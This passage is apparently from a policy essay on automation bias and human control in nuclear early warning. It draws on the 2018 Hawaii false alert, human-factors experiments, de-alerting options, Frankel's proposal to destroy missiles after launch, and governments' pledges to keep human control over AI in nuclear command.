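The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency did not need anyone's permission to send the correction. Its timeline (Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, 2018) says it acted "after getting authorization" from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs the alert network. But *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (DHS OIG, 2018), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the state already had the authority and that its staff knew this. They wanted advice because the first alert had been so serious. Once they reached FEMA, everyone agreed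 on the type of message within 45 seconds.

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had rehearsed only how to send a warning. It had refined its checklist over months of drills, but McGinnis (2018) pointed out in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC testimony to a Senate committee, that the checklist had no procedure for correcting a false warning. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

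The agency later wrote a correction template. If staff had had it in January, with a standing instruction to use it, they could probably have sent the correction at 8:12 along with the cancellation, about 33 minutes earlier than they did. The preparation would have taken a few hours.

The agency also began requiring two officers to approve every alert and test. McGinnis argued that this rule would have prevented the false alert, because nobody else on duty thought the attack was real. That seems right for Hawaii, where the second officer already understood that it was a drill. But two officers who had both misheard the recording would still have sent the alert, and pairs of students in Skitka's flight experiment did no better than students working alone.

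Buyers of alert software had also paid too little attention to whether it could cancel a message. DHS OIG found that FEMA approved products that could write and send a properly formatted message but did not require a way to cancel one. The city of Monterey Park, California, once sent a live message instead of a test, and its software could not cancel it. FEMA had recommended a cancel function in 2015, but some vendors had not added one.

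### Asking for consent or allowing a veto

The choice between a human in the loop, who must consent, and a human on the loop, who can only veto, matters most when the operator is busy or confused. Suppose he responds in time with probability *r* and, if he responds, recognises a wrong recommendation with probability *q*. The chance that a wrong action goes ahead is:

- *r* × (1 − *q*) if the machine waits for consent
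- 1 − *r* × *q* if the machine acts unless vetoed

If *r* is 60% and *q* is 50%, wrong actions go ahead 30% of the time when the machine needs consent and 70% when it acts unless vetoed. But when the threat is real, a machine that waits for consent fails to act at least 40% of the time. That may be acceptable for a nuclear launch, since submarines could still retaliate later. It is much less acceptable for a battery with seconds to intercept a missile heading for a city.

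Consent also protects against errors only if the person knows what he is approving. The officer in Hawaii gave his consent, and it did not prevent the error. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 airline pilots approve or reject actions proposed by their automation. The pilots often missed conflicts between the proposal and what they or air traffic control wanted, especially when they had little time.

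A reminder to check may not help much. When Skitka compared single students with pairs, she added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the automated aid for half of the crews. The added word had no effect on either type of error. A better prompt might require information that an officer can get only by checking, such as the latest reading from a named radar site. This would take the time of one call, and designers would have to test whether officers made the call.

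### Helping the operator judge the machine

People might rely less on a machine if they had to record their own judgement before seeing its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. Taken together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

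Having people answer first is a weaker remedy than it sounds. People in the drone and West Point experiments also answered first, and some still switched to wrong answers.

Recording the first judgement could still help the next person in the chain. If a warning officer enters "probably a test launch" and then changes it to "attack" after seeing the program's score, his commander can see that the program changed the officer's mind. If the commander sees only the final answer, he may count the officer and the program as two independent sources.

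Showing operators a machine's confidence in each case can also help. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots an imperfect aid for detecting ice on their aircraft. Half were told only how reliable it was overall, while the others also saw how its confidence changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice.

Officers can't learn how far to trust a missile-warning program in the same way, because nobody can compare its confidence ratings with the outcomes of real nuclear attacks. Its display would be more useful if it showed which sensors had detected something, which had not but should have, and whether their data had passed through the same computer. An intelligence report could also show which claims came from a chatbot. With those labels, the officers who nearly boarded a Chinese ship in 2026 might have checked the central claim sooner. These details take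 time to read, so a display that shows all of them could take too long to read to be useful.

### Training and accountability

Skitka also compared three kinds of training. Every crew had six opportunities to follow a wrong instruction from the aid.

| What crews learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
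| How people over-rely on such aids, and how to avoid it | 2.59 |

The third kind of training cut these errors by about a third compared with the first. That is a substantial gain for a cheap measure, but crews still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The training did not significantly change how often crews missed events that the aid had not announced.

Practice with deliberate failures seems to make people check more. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students manage a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, although the training did not guarantee they would catch a wrong one. The result supports Tao's suggestion that operators should see such failures, but neither experiment tested people who had used a system for years.

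The false alarms used in drills should also vary. Officers who practise only with impossible missile counts may learn to spot obvious errors but not to question a false alarm that looks realistic. Some drills should simulate genuine attacks, or officers may learn that the right answer is always to reject the alarm.

Training needs to run on its own system, as NORAD learned in 1979 when test data caused a false alarm. Hawaii's alert software used the same screens and log-in for tests and live alerts, and the FCC recommended separating them. It also recommended leaving the phrase "this is not a drill" out of future missile drills, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

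The evidence on accountability is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. The pilots may already have felt responsible for their aircraft, and a sample of 25 pilots is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

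What an officer is accountable for probably matters as much as whether he is accountable at all. If his superiors punish missed attacks and late reports but never false alarms, accountability may make him pass on a doubtful warning faster. They could instead review whether he checked the available evidence, even when the outcome was harmless.

### Separate data and rehearsed halts

Separate data paths have the best record of any safeguard against false warnings, since they exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes. They complement dual phenomenology by keeping one broken computer from corrupting the data from both kinds of sensor. They require extra equipment and staff, and they cause delay when the sources disagree during a real attack.

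In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, argues that an AI given all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for an attack. A realistic tape contains everything the sensors would report, so someone would have to look outside those data to reject it. This is true if the tape replaces the data from every sensor, but in 1979 the satellites and radars themselves showed nothing unusual, and a program connected directly to them might have detected the mismatch. It would be a mistake to feed the program only the merged data and then remove the direct feeds because the program seemed to make them unnecessary.

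Organisations can prepare to cancel a response just as they prepare to start one. Each crew needs to know who can order a halt, how the order will reach it, and how to tell that the order is genuine. An exercise could begin with a false warning, let forces start preparing, and withdraw the warning several minutes later. Planners would then measure how long the last crew took to stop, since the median time could be misleading if a single crew missed the order and carried out the response.

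Crews would still have to check that an order cancelling a launch did not come from an enemy. Halting early preparations carries less risk. Officers may be willing to act sooner if they can tell bomber crews to switch off their engines while the investigation of the warning continues.

Improvised halts are harder to trust. On 10 January 1984, a guidance-computer fault led to a report that a Minuteman missile was starting its launch sequence by itself. Security forces rushed to park a truck on top of the silo, according to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*. The officer in charge later denied any real danger of launch. Still, parking a truck there was an established procedure, which suggests that planners thought they might need a way to stop a missile if the electronic controls failed.

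### Ending launch on warning and lowering alert levels

A president could end launch on warning by ordering planners to stop preparing it as an option. Presidents would then wait for nuclear explosions before deciding whether to retaliate, so a false alarm would not lead to a launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the United States could remove rapid-launch options and take its land-based missiles off high alert while keeping a strong deterrent.

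Launch on warning became attractive partly because the alternatives cost more. The Pentagon once planned to move 200 large missiles among 5,000 shelters, along 8,000 miles of special roads, to hide their locations from the Soviet Union, but Nevada and Utah objected. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, the Pentagon eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing silos and adopted launch under attack as an "interim" measure for all its silo missiles, which is still in place.

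The main objection is that an enemy could destroy missiles left in their silos. A reply on the Arms Control Association's website defends the option of launching before the warheads arrive, on the ground that an attacker might use thousands of warheads on empty silos. But the attack could leave the attacker worse off even if the silos were full. The United States has about 400 Minuteman missiles, most with one warhead. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo would use about 800 to destroy at most slightly more than 400, and American submarines could still retaliate.

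A policy of waiting would not physically prevent a quick launch, so a president could abandon it during a crisis. Other countries also could not confirm that he had kept it. Lowering the alert level would make a quick launch harder. Crews could open safety switches inside the silos, remove parts from the missiles, or store the warheads elsewhere. Restoring the missiles might then take hours or days, by which time a false warning would be obvious.

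Critics fear a race to restore alert levels in a crisis. Suppose two countries each need 24 hours to make 400 missiles ready, and one starts six hours before the other. If both work at a steady rate, the first will have 100 missiles ready when the second starts. If each missile carries one warhead, those 100 missiles could destroy at most a quarter of the other side's silos. If each carries ten, the first country could aim two warheads at every silo and have 200 left.

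The race is therefore most dangerous when missiles carry many warheads and the other side has few weapons that would survive. A country could reduce that danger by keeping some submarines at sea ready to retaliate. Using safety switches to take missiles off alert is cheap and quick to reverse, but satellites can't detect the switches. Removing warheads gives more time and is easier for inspectors to verify, but it costs more and makes a return to alert easier to notice.

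The United States lowered alert levels in 1991, when it took its bombers off alert, removed their weapons, and quickly made its older Minuteman II missiles unable to launch. Those changes show that lowering alert levels is practical, but because they came as the Cold War was ending, they don't show how a return to alert would go in a crisis.

### Destroying a missile after launch

Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, proposed a system that could destroy American missiles in flight during the 20 minutes or more between the discovery of a false warning and the landing of their warheads.

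Sensors at the missile fields and in orbit would report the launch to a control centre. The officials authorised to decide on launches would also decide whether to destroy the missile. If they chose to destroy it, the control centre would send a code through satellites to a receiver on each re-entry vehicle, the part of the missile that carries a warhead back into the atmosphere. Frankel calculated that a transmitter in high orbit would need only about 12 watts.

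The code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, matching one stored in the weapon. There are about 4.3 billion possible strings. If the receiver allowed 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of success. Storing parts of the codes in different places would make them harder to steal.

Simply disarming the warhead would be cheapest, but the target country could not see that it was harmless and might retaliate. That country might also suspect that a conventional explosion was a trick. Frankel therefore suggested setting off a very small nuclear explosion in space, which the target country could recognise from its X-rays. The launching country would also send the missile's exact path over a hotline.

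The usual objection to a recall or self-destruct mechanism is that an enemy might misuse it. General Thomas Power, who once led Strategic Air Command, warned that it could let agents "dud" the weapon, according to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. In response, Frankel proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism. A president who had irreversibly decided to launch could send this code so that an enemy could no longer exploit the mechanism.

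That answer works less well for launch on warning. The president would have to leave the mechanism on to be able to stop the missiles if the warning proved false. But if the attack was real, an enemy with stolen codes could destroy the retaliatory missiles while the mechanism was on.

The system would also be much more useful for one stray missile than for a mass launch. If it destroyed each of 400 warheads with 99% reliability, independently of the others, about four would reach their targets, and the chance of stopping all 400 would be about 2%. Hundreds of nuclear explosions in space, even small ones, could also damage the satellites that relayed the codes. The other country would see hundreds of missiles coming and might launch its own before the destruct order took effect.

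Frankel thought the extra time would make launch on warning more credible, because leaders could still correct a mistake. This could also make them more willing to launch. Frankel mentions that a president might play "chicken" with missiles he could recall, but considers this unrealistic. A system that completely stopped 90% of mistaken launches would still increase the number that did harm if leaders became more than ten times as likely to launch by mistake. An increase that large seems unlikely, though nobody can test it.

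Frankel's case is strongest for an accidental or unauthorised launch of one or a few missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon involved in such an accident. Frankel searched for an official American study of how to do this after launch and found none. A study would cost little compared with the satellites and modified warheads, and it could examine whether the codes would be secure against modern attacks.

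### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but their words cover different parts of the sequence.

| Commitment | Operative words | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear policy, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | What that person must know or check |
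| US–China statement, November 2024 | "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Whether machines may supply all the warnings and advice |
| US defence legislation for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | How the president reaches a decision |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | What level is appropriate |

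The 2022 American wording covers the most, because early warning informs the president's decision. But Lin imagines a fully automated chain that takes in satellite and radar data and gives the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. This would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, because the leader would still make the final decision, but the leader would have no other information to judge the recommendation by.

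Britain has promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, a promise that Lin's chain could also satisfy. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", even without exact definitions, because they make people ask what the human is supposed to do. Meaningful control in a warning centre would have to include evidence from outside the machine, enough time to consider it and authority to stop the response, all of which a government could test for.

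The defence legislation states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out the president's orders. This policy would rule out a machine that launched missiles without an order, as Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would. It gives much less protection against an order based on a false assessment. A separate 2023 bill in Congress would have barred federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

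Directive 3000.09, which deals with autonomous weapons, has practical requirements that resemble the lessons from Hawaii. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But the directive covers weapon systems, and a chatbot that writes an intelligence report or a program that assesses a missile warning can influence the use of force without being part of a weapon.

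UN General Assembly resolutions have political weight but do not bind states. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for consultations on autonomous weapons. A year later it adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command that called for human control and oversight, but the United States and Russia voted against it. A government may oppose such a resolution for reasons other than wanting AI to make launch decisions, but general agreement on the principle has not led to a text that all states accept.

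In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help if an automated system did something its owner had not intended. But India reportedly did not use its hotline to Pakistan when it accidentally fired a missile in 2022. The new channel will be useful in a fast-moving incident only if duty officers know when to use it and can do so before their superiors finish investigating.

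### Lin's case for judging each use separately

Lin thinks arguments for or against "AI in nuclear command" are too broad, because the term covers everything from word-processing software to advice on a nuclear strike. He wants governments to weigh the costs and benefits of each use. Lower-risk uses have small consequences if they go wrong, leave time for human review, have clear standards for success, and let operators isolate a failed system and limit the damage. It also helps if businesses are already developing similar tools.

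Predicting which missile parts need replacing meets most of these conditions. Engineers can inspect a part before acting on the prediction, and airlines face similar maintenance problems. Combining all warning data into one judgement meets hardly any of them. A mistake could be catastrophic, officers have only minutes to review the judgement, and there are no past nuclear missile attacks to test the system on.

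The same approach can also separate tasks within early warning. If a program flags a conflict between radar and satellite data, an officer has something specific to check and can still use the original data if the program breaks. He has less to check if the program replaces those data with a single probability. Lin also thinks AI could help strengthen human control, for example by helping to control access to nuclear weapons.

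A program's risk also depends on the forces it serves. Lin notes that getting rid of vulnerable silo missiles would reduce the danger from false warnings, because nobody would need to launch those missiles quickly. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a false warning of an attack on missile silos would put less pressure on a British prime minister than on an American president.

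Programs outside nuclear command can create nuclear risks too. In *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) imagines an AI with permission to attack satellites during a conventional war. If the enemy also used those satellites for its nuclear forces, it might think a nuclear attack was coming. A review limited to nuclear systems would miss this danger. Lin also lists the danger that an enemy will use AI to interfere with a country's nuclear command or feed false information to its leaders. Careful limits on the country's own programs would not remove that threat.

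Lin expects little from international limits on AI in nuclear forces, because inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing. The satellites that count silos can't see software, and a government could hide a program's purpose or replace the program after an inspection. He puts more hope in limits that countries impose on themselves.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) is more hopeful about cooperation, and argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards". Lin's objection is strongest against agreements that depend on the other side's restraint, such as a ban on using AI to find submarines. It matters less for a promise to keep separate sensor feeds or rehearse cancellations, because a country that kept such a promise would be less likely to start a war by mistake even if its rival was cheating.
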